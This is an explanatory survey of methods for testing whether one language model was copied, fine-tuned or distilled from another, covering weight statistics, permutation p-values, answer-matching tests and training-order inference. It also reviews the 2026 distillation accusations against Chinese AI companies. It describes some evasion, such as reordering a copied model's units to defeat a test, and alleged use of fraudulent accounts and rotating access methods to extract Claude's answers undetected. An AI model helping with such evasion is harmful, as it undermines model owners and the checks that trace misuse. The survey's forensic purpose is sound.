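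Their test uses the four weight tables of the attention step: query, key, value and output. For each kind of table, the examiner calculates the standard deviation of all its weights in every layer, which gives a list

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L)

for a model with L layers, where σ now stands for a standard deviation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations lay between 0.3 and 0.7.

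Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation that month. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The statistic itself works well. In Zhang and Goldstein's tests on LeaFBench, it detected 99.2 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate, better than HuRef. Yoon and colleagues also showed that its curves barely changed in several known fine-tunes and remained similar in Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller dense model.

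But these results do not provide an error rate for a case like Pangu's. LeaFBench lacks some kinds of altered model, including enlarged ones. Chen and colleagues found scores of about 1.00 for known fine-tunes, but the scores for independent pairs overlapped considerably with those for pairs from the same series. Their own measure is closely related to the standard deviation. If the weights in a table average about zero, t(W) is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of weights, and a correlation ignores constant factors. Both methods therefore measure how the typical size of the weights changes with depth. That pattern may depend on the developer's choice of architecture and training settings as well as on the origin of the weights.

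The comparison lacked two kinds of control. One is a set of independent models with about the same depth, width and training settings as Qwen2.5-14B, which would show how often a correlation of 0.927 arises without copying. The other is a set of models known to be upcycled and then trained on trillions more tokens, since Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion. Without these controls, the correlation shows only that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were unusually similar for the models in the sample. That is a good reason to run a stronger test, but not enough to support Yoon and colleagues' accusations of plagiarism and fabrication. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models and listed it under "models of unclear origin".

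### How random starting weights produce a p-value

All the methods described so far produce a score that the examiner needs control models to interpret. The independence tests by Zhu and colleagues avoid that need by using a symmetry in how training begins.

Before training, the developer gives each of the h units in a layer random weights from the same distribution, so unit 5 could just as easily have received the weights that went to unit 9. The usual training methods apply the same update rule to every unit, so if these two units had started with each other's weights, they would have finished with each other's weights too. All h! orderings of the finished units were therefore equally likely.

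A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order of units within each layer, because further training changes a unit's weights without moving them to another position. An independent model would match that order only by chance. For a layer of just ten units, the probability of a full match is one in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of units.

The most direct version of the test takes four steps:

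1. Measure the similarity of the two models, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Randomly reorder the units of one model, which does not change its answers.
3. Measure the similarity again, and repeat this for T random orderings.
4. Count the reordered copies that are at least as similar to the other model as the original is, and call this number k.

The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

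If the models are independent, the original ordering is no more special than the random ones, so p is equally likely to take any of its possible values. With T = 99, the smallest possible p is 0.01, and getting a much smaller p would require far too many repetitions.

A faster version pairs each unit i of one model with its most similar counterpart π(i) in the other, using every unit once. It then checks whether the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

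r = 1 − 6Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

For independent models, π is a random ordering and r is close to 0. For a fine-tuned copy, most units pair with their own descendants and r is close to 1. A standard formula, t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)), converts r into a p-value for the layer. An examiner could reorder each layer separately, so the p-values of the L layers are independent. Fisher's method combines them by comparing −2Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

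### Results on 210 pairs

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models from six separate families, all with the same architecture. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related and 141 were independent. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2.

| Compared with Llama 2 | Related? | p from distance, 99 reorderings | p from matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
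| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The tests identified all 69 related pairs. The related models included Llemma, which had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. For the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected in theory. The examiner can therefore set the false positive rate by choosing the threshold. A threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags about one independent pair in 100, and a threshold of one in a million would almost certainly have flagged none of the 141.

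Comparing outputs worked much less well. Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of two unrelated models, Llama 1 and Amber, than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

Comparing two models trained in the same way on the same data is a harder test. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models with the same architecture and dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points during the first 18 billion tokens of training and found no sign of dependence. That is less than 1 per cent of Llama 2's training, so the result does not rule out some convergence much later. However, the independent pairs among the 21 finished models make such convergence unlikely.

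### Pruned models and single components

The basic test fails if the models have different shapes or if someone has reordered the suspect's units after training. A second test by Zhu and colleagues handles both cases. In most current language models, each unit in a feed-forward layer has two sets of incoming weights, "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets together. The examiner pairs the units of the two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two pairings agree, which doesn't depend on the order of the units.

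This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were also spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and it again found every related pair. It can also compare individual layers. Meta has said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta had kept.

The faster matching method can also test individual tables. Some of StripedHyena's layers came from Mistral 7B, although the two models differ in overall design. In StripedHyena's first block, the p-value was 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the attention query table but 0.72 for the up table. Such results would help in a dispute about one borrowed component, as in Naver's case.

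Zhang and Goldstein developed a different test that needs only the embedding tables, which hold a list of n numbers for each token. Their method finds the rotation that best aligns the two tables, then the reordering closest to that rotation. It measures their agreement with a number c, which equals n for an exact copy. The p-value is approximately

p = n! · exp(−c²/2),

where the factor n! allows for all the reorderings that the method could have chosen.

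One experiment applied the test to a model with n = 896 whose embeddings had been discarded and whose tokenizer had been replaced. The model was then trained further. For this n, c has to exceed about 102 before p drops below 1. After 1.6 billion tokens c was 94.5, so the test found no evidence of derivation. After 3.3 billion it was 179.6, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings had adapted to the old layers, which made the origin of those layers detectable.

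The method made no errors on LeaFBench, but its p-values have a weaker basis than those of Zhu and colleagues because they depend on the assumption that every rotation is equally likely for independent models. Zhang and Goldstein prove this for the case where one table is still random, but not for two trained tables.

### What a very small p-value means

A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ is the probability of such a close match if the two models had independent starting weights and training treated all units alike, not the probability that the developer is innocent. A mislabelled file or a mistake in the test is far more likely than one in 10³⁰⁷, so beyond a certain point smaller p-values do not strengthen the evidence. The assumptions of the test by Zhu and colleagues have to hold for only one of the two models, so the owner of the source model, who knows how it was trained, does not have to trust the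 suspect's account.

Zhu and colleagues also define independence narrowly. They treat only the starting weights as random, so two models count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one is a distilled copy of the other. This definition suits a rule that requires training from scratch, such as the South Korean ministry's, but not a rule against learning from a competitor's answers. A developer can also defeat the basic test by reordering a copied model's units, so a high p-value does not prove that a model is independent.

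Like Thakur and Khoury's score, a low p-value does not show which model was copied. The two models may also have started from the same random numbers. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random seeds on two datasets, and their test linked the models with the same seed even when the data differed. Two developers who use the same public training code, model size and seed could therefore produce related weights without either copying a trained model.

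## Testing a model that can only be queried

An examiner with only query access can compare two models' answers much as chess testers compare engines' moves. The examiner puts the same questions to the suspect and the source, counts how often their answers agree, and compares that rate with the agreement between independent models.

### Counting matching answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical test. The examiner sends the same short, unfinished sentences to the source, the suspect and a set of control models, and records only the first token of each reply. Each sentence should allow several continuations. Almost any model would continue "To be or not to" with "be", so a match there is weak evidence of derivation.

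The agreement μ between two models is the share of prompts on which they give the same token. The examiner calculates μ for the suspect and the source, and μᵢ for the suspect and each control model i. The test then asks how surprising the difference would be if the source were really no closer to the suspect than the control is. In the usual form of this test, with T prompts,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2a(1 − a)/T),

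where a is the average of μ and μᵢ. For example, if the suspect agrees with the source on 62 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55 per cent, z is about 3.2 and the p-value about 0.0007.

The source has to beat every control. Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter limit for more comparisons. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. With ten controls, even the strictest limit is 0.005, so the suspect in the example would count as derived.

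Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two groups of models from Hugging Face, more than 600 in total. Precision is the share of the test's positive findings that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that it traced to their parents.

| Prompts | Precision, 1 to 4 billion weights | Recall, 1 to 4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall, under 1 billion weights |
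|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall 80 to 90 per cent. Results were similar with 500 prompts chosen because the known models disagreed most on them. All these models are small by current standards.

Precision falls as the number of prompts rises because a larger sample makes smaller differences significant. If the suspect agrees with the source on 58 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 55 per cent, the p-value is about 0.09 with 1,000 prompts but 0.01 with 3,000. The difference may be real even if no copying took place. The 5 per cent error limit covers only chance in the choice of prompts, so it does not protect an independent developer whose model happens to resemble the source more than the controls do.

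The test therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two independent medical models may well give similar answers, and a general-purpose control would not reveal this.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear false positive involving two models from Pythia, a family that EleutherAI trained on a public dataset. EleutherAI trained one model on the full dataset and the other, separately, on a version without duplicates. The two models agreed on 79.8 per cent of prompts, whereas the first model agreed with one of its own fine-tuned copies on 77.1 per cent. The closest control reached 64.5 per cent, so the test would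 have linked the two independent models with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the training data, which may have raised the agreement, but the controls also included no other model trained on that dataset.

### Traces of the training order

The method that Kuditipudi and colleagues propose instead works even if two developers used identical data. Language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and developers normally shuffle their data at random. A model built from the source should therefore find the later passages slightly more predictable. The test has four steps:

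1. Draw a random sample of n passages from the source's training data and note the position of each in the training order.
2. Find the probability that the suspect assigns to each passage.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the probabilities and the positions.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value.

An independent model may have learned from the same passages, but the source's shuffle had no influence on it. Every order of the passages was equally likely, whatever probabilities the model assigns to them. Any correlation between the probabilities and the order is therefore due to chance, and the examiner can calculate how often chance would produce one that large. The weight test by Zhu and colleagues uses the same reasoning, with randomly initialised units instead of shuffled passages. The examiner needs no control models to set the false positive rate.

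The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. A correlation of r over n passages is roughly r√n standard deviations from zero. With r = 0.01, a result from 10,000 passages is one standard deviation from zero, which could easily be chance, but a million passages give ten standard deviations and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

An independent reference model can make the test more sensitive. Some passages are easier to predict than others regardless of when they appeared in training, and subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes much of this variation. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, a closely matched reference model lowered the p-value from 0.21 to 8 × 10⁻²⁰. A poorly matched reference model weakens the test but does not create false positives, as long as it is independent of the source's training run.

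Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and of OLMo, another family with public training data. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In the three cases with the weakest evidence, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. One OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although the test then needed 256 million tokens of queries.

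The two Pythia models that the matching test had linked gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.96 when tested against each other's training order. The method also uncovered an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, EleutherAI trained pythia-2.8b-deduped on the dataset without duplicates, but the model showed no trace of that dataset's order and matched the order of the full dataset with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

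The suspect model's token probabilities are the most convenient input, but the examiner can estimate them from text by checking whether the model continues a passage with the correct token. An experiment that took one reply to each of three million passages gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Their calculation implies 56 million requests, which would take more than six days at 100 a second, and the provider would probably notice.

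The harder requirement to meet is having the training data in its original order, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one part, such as Wikipedia articles, so outsiders could check the result. Outsiders would also need evidence that the order is genuine, because an accuser who already had the suspect model's answers could sort the passages to match them and produce any p-value.

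A variant uses text the suspect has already produced. The source's owner repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. For an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. That experiment used only two copies, and the suspect was the unmodified source. In tests on very small models, the method stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on about 1 per cent as many documents as the source was trained on.

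A low p-value in any of these tests shows that the suspect depends on the source's training run. In principle, a distilled model could also learn a faint trace of the training order from the source's answers.

### Comparing choices instead of wording

A chat service usually places the user's message in a template and may add a system prompt, which gives the model hidden instructions about how to behave. A model that receives half a sentence in this form may comment on it instead of continuing it. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by applying the agreement score of Nikolić and colleagues, without the control models, to 770 pairs of models. They detected 81.6 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate when every model received plain text, but 19.4 per cent when each model received its normal format.

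Specially designed prompts are one possible remedy. Hu and colleagues add a string of tokens to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and adjust it until the source is slightly more likely to output one of two chosen words. They then check whether the suspect is also more likely to output that word. They report high detection rates and almost no false positives on 693 derived models from five sources. But when Zhang and colleagues tested a reduced version on their own model pairs, using only text replies, it detected only 7.1 per cent of related pairs. They used fewer word pairs and less optimisation because the full method would have taken more than 240 days on a single graphics processor.

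Stemma, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, uses multiple-choice questions, so the examiner can ignore the wording and record only which option the model picked. They call the set of questions that a model answers with a given option a "decision region", and test how far the suspect has kept the source's regions. The examiner starts with 3,000 exam questions and keeps those that meet three conditions:

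- The source picks the same wrong answer in most arrangements of the options.
- It prefers that answer by a clear margin, so modest retraining is unlikely to change it.
- An unrelated model seldom picks it.

The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The examiner asks the suspect each question four times, with the options in different positions, and the score is the share of the 160 replies that match the source's choice. Building the fingerprint takes about four and a half minutes and requires access to the source's token probabilities. Testing a suspect takes 38 seconds.

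Wrong answers, like the pointless code that Rybka shared with Crafty, are useful evidence because independent developers have little reason to end up with the same ones. With 40 questions chosen at random, the method found only 14.3 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Choosing only questions that the source model got wrong raised this to 43.9 per cent, and the remaining selection steps raised it to 87.8 per cent.

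Zhang and colleagues also tested the suspects with added system prompts, including one that told the model to act as Stephen Hawking, with retrieved documents placed before the question, and with different levels of randomness in word choice. Stemma detected 93.5 per cent of related pairs in this test. It did better than in the main test partly because the suspects were standard chat versions of the sources, not fine-tuned or merged models.

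These rates are less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on the same 672 unrelated pairs they used to measure errors. A 1 per cent rate allowed at most six false matches, so the true rate could plausibly be nearly twice as high. The researchers advise against basing an accusation on a Stemma score alone.

### One suspect and 500 possible sources

The error rates so far apply to a single comparison. An examiner who does not know where a model came from may want to check it against every well-known model. Suppose there are 500 candidates, none of them the source, and each comparison has a 1 per cent false positive rate. The expected number of false matches is

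500 × 0.01 = 5.

If 500 independent comparisons each have a 1 per cent chance of a false match, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent, so an innocent developer would almost certainly face an accusation.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. With 500 comparisons, keeping the chance of any false match at 1 per cent means limiting the error rate of each comparison to 0.01/500, or one in 50,000. The Holm version starts at the same limit and helps very little when there is only one true source to find.

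The correction makes the test miss more copies. Stemma found 87.8 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate. If scores for related and unrelated pairs follow bell curves of equal width, that result puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, and the average for related pairs 3.49 standard deviations above it. The correction raises the threshold to 4.11, so the test would miss most related pairs.

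| False positive rate per comparison | Expected false matches among 500 | Chance of finding the true source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 88% |
| 1 in 500 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.01 | 27% |

In this example the correction raises the share of missed copies from 12 to 73 per cent. The strictest threshold is also impossible to verify, because 672 unrelated pairs are too few to measure an error rate of one in 50,000. The correction affects the training-order test much less, since a p-value of 10⁻⁸ multiplied by 500 is still only 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the examiner would need the training order of all 500 candidates.

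As with chess moves, it is more practical to use the loose threshold as a first filter and then check the five or six matches against other evidence, such as weights or training records. Repeating the test with new prompts would remove matches due to luck, but two models that really do answer alike would match again.

For a list of candidates, Nikolić and colleagues instead use an extended test that picks the candidate most similar to the suspect and requires it to beat all the other candidates as well as the controls. This avoids a long list of false matches, but it can identify only one parent. If the list includes both the suspect's parent and its grandparent, the two may be about equally similar to the suspect, and the test may identify neither.

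### Suspects with several ancestors

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, designed a method that can return several ancestors, or none:

1. Measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's on the same prompts.
2. Check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all candidates were equally distant. To simulate chance, shuffle the measured differences among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and repeat this many times.
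3. If the p-value is at or below the chosen limit α, move that candidate into the "provenance set" and repeat the check on the rest.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 models with up to about 3 billion weights. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates and α = 0.05, the set contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The benchmark consisted of chains in which each model was fine-tuned from the one before, so the results are weak evidence about merged models. The experiments used about 100,000 prompts, far more than the other matching tests, although fewer were often enough when there was only one ancestor.

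The number of candidates matters less here than in separate comparisons. If none of them is an ancestor and all are equally distant from the suspect, the set stays empty unless the first check goes wrong, which happens with probability α regardless of the list's length. Real candidates are not equally distant, and Qiu and colleagues, who used lists of at most 100 candidates, found that larger lists caused some errors because they were more likely to include close relatives of the true source.

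The mathematical guarantee is that, with enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 1 − α. This limits missed ancestors but not false accusations, which matter more to a developer who denies copying. The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates whose answers differ least from the suspect's. But Qiu and colleagues found that a model is less similar to its grandparents than to its parents, and the Pythia example shows that an independent model can be more similar than a real descendant.

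They also propose using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score", where a high value is evidence that a model is original. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor on the list and was close to zero for the others. But a high p-value means only that no candidate stood out, which could also happen if the examiner used too few prompts or left the true source off the list.

### What a live service hides

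Most of these experiments used published models that the researchers ran themselves. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested live services, using the number of prompt tokens that a service reports with each answer. If two services use the same tokenizer, their counts for the same text should differ by a constant amount, because a hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens every time. The score is the share of 30 test texts that have the most common difference.

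On 12 pairs of services, this score perfectly distinguished same-family pairs from the others. Chen then fixed the threshold and tried 12 new pairs. Only six gave usable results, because services limited the number of requests, refused some of them or left out the token count. Four of these six were same-family pairs, and the test correctly identified two of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.79 in the first round, but dated versions of the same two models scored 0.43 in the second. Chen could not tell whether the tokenizer, the template, a hidden prompt or something else caused the drop.

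Token counts are a weak signal of ancestry because unrelated models can share a tokenizer, but the problems in this experiment could also affect stronger tests. A threshold that works perfectly on the pairs used to choose it may fail on new ones. One Qwen pair scored between 0.67 and 1.00 in three runs on the same texts, so a single run could have put it on either side of the threshold. Examiners also need to record missing answers separately, because a refused request is not evidence that two models differ.

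A provider can also change the model during a test. *AdaptPrint* (2026), another method for identifying models behind online services, assumes that the model stays the same during a short exchange. That assumption is reasonable for Stemma's 160 questions, but much less so for a training-order test that takes a week. An examiner who keeps dated copies of all answers could at least look for a sudden change.

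Routing is harder to deal with, because a service may send easy questions to one model and difficult ones to another, and the examiner normally sees only the final answer. Suppose a derived model agrees with the source on 80 per cent of prompts and an unrelated one on 55 per cent. A service that sends 30 per cent of requests to the derived model and the rest to the unrelated one would agree with the source on 62.5 per cent, which could easily pass for ordinary similarity. Grouping the prompts by subject or difficulty might reveal the mixture, but only if the service routes them on that basis.

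Even if a service runs a single, unchanging model, models from the same developer are difficult to tell apart by their answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite an earlier method that found Mistral 7B versions 0.1 and 0.2, which they describe as independently trained, more alike than version 0.1 and any of its fine-tuned copies. A rival's model trained on much the same public data could also be mistaken for a copy. The order in which the source model saw its training data can help distinguish copies from independently trained models, but usually only the source's developer has that record.

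## When a model is trained on another's answers

Two models may also give similar answers because one was trained on the other's. Distillation can pass on much of a teacher model's ability to a student without copying any of the teacher's weights, so comparing weights does not reveal it, as Thakur and Khoury found with small models.

If a service returns the probabilities of candidate tokens along with the text, the student can learn from all of them, for example 90 per cent for one word and 8 per cent for another, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) explained. Training reduces

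loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens 90, 8 and 2 per cent, and the student gives them 60, 30 and 10. The loss is about 0.60. It reaches its minimum, about 0.38, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

If the service returns only text, p is 1 for the token the teacher chose and 0 for the rest, so the loss becomes −log q(chosen token). Developers use the same loss to train models on ordinary web pages, where the only difference is who wrote the text. A developer whose web data contains another model's answers is therefore distilling that model to some extent, perhaps without knowing it.

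### Learning a rival's evaluation function

Van den Herik and colleagues provisionally chose a narrow reading of "derived", under which an evaluation function learned from a rival's engine does not count because nobody has directly translated or re-expressed the code. That reading may miss near-copies of older evaluation functions, which are weighted sums of features. Suppose a programmer knows the n features that a rival's engine uses but not their weights. If the engine displays its score for any position, the programmer can collect scores for n suitably different positions and solve the resulting n equations for the exact weights. In practice the engine rounds its scores and searches ahead, so the programmer would use many more positions and choose the weights that fit best. These would still be close to the rival's weights, even though the programmer had never examined the engine's code.

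A student network can evaluate positions much like its teacher and still have entirely different weights, because different sets of weights can produce similar evaluations.

### The quarrel over Leela and Stockfish data

By 2020 chess programmers were openly training small networks on positions that a stronger engine had scored. Under TCEC's guidelines, they were supposed to use their own engine's data instead. Writing on a programmers' forum, Corbit (2020, *Dangerous turn*) called the ban on training other networks with Stockfish's data "the height of ignorance". He asked whether the data would still belong to Stockfish's team if independent testers had produced it.

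Madeleine Birchfield objected that TCEC allowed Allie+Stein to use a network trained on Leela's data but was stricter with the small networks. She called this a double standard and wanted TCEC to allow both or forbid both. Her complaint was justified, because Allie+Stein had entered under the earlier rule about unique parts and TCEC was now treating the same practice in two ways. One possible reason to be stricter with the small networks is that many engines shared the same network code, so the training data was one of the few things that set them apart. One programmer in the discussion thought it important to preserve engines' "personalities" by training each network on its own engine's evaluations.

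Birchfield also asked how training a network differed from tuning an ordinary evaluation function, since Ethereal had once used Stockfish data for tuning. Another question was whether a game between two grandmasters would count as Stockfish data if Stockfish repeated it while playing itself.

Even the programmers who used a dataset could be wrong about its origin. Daniel Shawul, the author of Scorpio, said that others had tuned their engines on positions from the Zurichess project scored by Stockfish. Another programmer replied that the files contained only the results of games played by Zurichess. The difference matters because a score is an engine's own evaluation of a position, whereas a result depends on how both sides played.

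In the 2021 discussion *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?*, Connor McMonigle, who wrote the engine Seer, listed where several engines' training data came from. Ethereal's came from its own games and its own evaluation function. Stockfish had started in the same way, but its latest networks were trained on Leela's data. Seer did not learn from another engine. Its training began with endgames whose results are known exactly and worked backwards to positions with more pieces, which McMonigle took from human games.

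McMonigle also wrote that the developers of Igel and Rubi had worked hard to train networks on only their own engines' evaluations, but neither had come close to a network that Sergio Vieri had trained using Stockfish. This is one programmer's account, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a strong engine's data can matter more than the training code. Shawul thought the emphasis on original training code was misplaced and that rewriting what already existed did not make anyone original. He had trained Scorpio's small network on the output of its own larger one, which is also distillation but does not use a rival's work.

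### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 the US company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
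|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grades for answers, uncontroversial replies to political questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure and the company's public product plans |

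OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee that month. It said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, Just Security reported.

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. It alleged that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

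The US government had been making similar claims since April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that distilled models' abilities would hold up over time. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. In a post quoted in Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026), he said "We have information" but did not describe it. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between access methods to avoid detection.

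In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

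The advisory names the US models that each company allegedly used, but some of the dates do not fit. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after that period. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January, so it could not have used either model to train it. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions of V3, but the advisory's entry on the company does not distinguish between versions.

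Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and run. A company would not need fake accounts to learn from that model.

### What the companies and Beijing replied

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported the June accusation. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common compression technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

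A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered the July accusation on social media. Shen quotes his argument that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days.

That is a good reply to a claim that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable's answers. It is a weaker reply to a claim that Moonshot used them in a late stage of fine-tuning, which can take much less time. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, and at that rate a company could collect 9.6 million in 15 days. Collecting for that long would leave less time for training and testing, so the dates limit how many of Fable's answers Moonshot could have used but don't rule out that it used some.

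China's commerce ministry also pointed to the short interval. In a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*), it said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, and claimed that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET noted that the ministry denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

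The ministry's comparison depends on how a company obtained the answers. A developer that publishes a model under a permissive licence may have agreed to let others train on the model's answers, but a developer whose terms forbid this has not.

### What account records can prove

Anthropic's February report contains evidence about the requests but no test of a finished model. Anthropic connected the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases through partners that had seen the same activity on their own systems. It wrote that it was making the evidence available, but it published only descriptions of its records and one approximate prompt, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

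Signs of coordination between accounts are more informative than the number of exchanges per account. In the alleged Alibaba campaign, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In another case, Anthropic reported that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests with identical patterns and coordinated timing.

Some of the traffic could have had a purpose other than distillation, even if it broke Anthropic's terms. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a programmer there who only wants help with code may use a reseller. According to Anthropic, one reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software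 development.

Ordinary use is a less convincing explanation for other requests. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. Repeating such requests at scale produces training examples. The MiniMax case is the strongest of the three because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched the company's public plans.

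Evidence that a company collected another model's answers does not show how many it used for training or how much they improved the released model. Similarly, Rajlich had admitted studying Fruit's source code, but the ICGA's investigators still had to compare Fruit with his engine, Rybka.

Some uses of a teacher would also be difficult to detect in the student. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can train a student to earn higher grades without showing it the teacher's wording. Another developer might take only the teacher's questions and have its own model answer them. Both methods transfer something valuable, but a search for Claude's typical phrases might find nothing.

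### When a model calls itself Claude or GPT

A chatbot sometimes gives another company's name when a user asks what it is. The model is only predicting a likely answer to the question, though people often take the answer as an admission of copying. Since late 2022, people have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations online, including many in which the chatbot introduces itself. A developer who trains on web pages will pick up some of these introductions without sending any requests to the other company.

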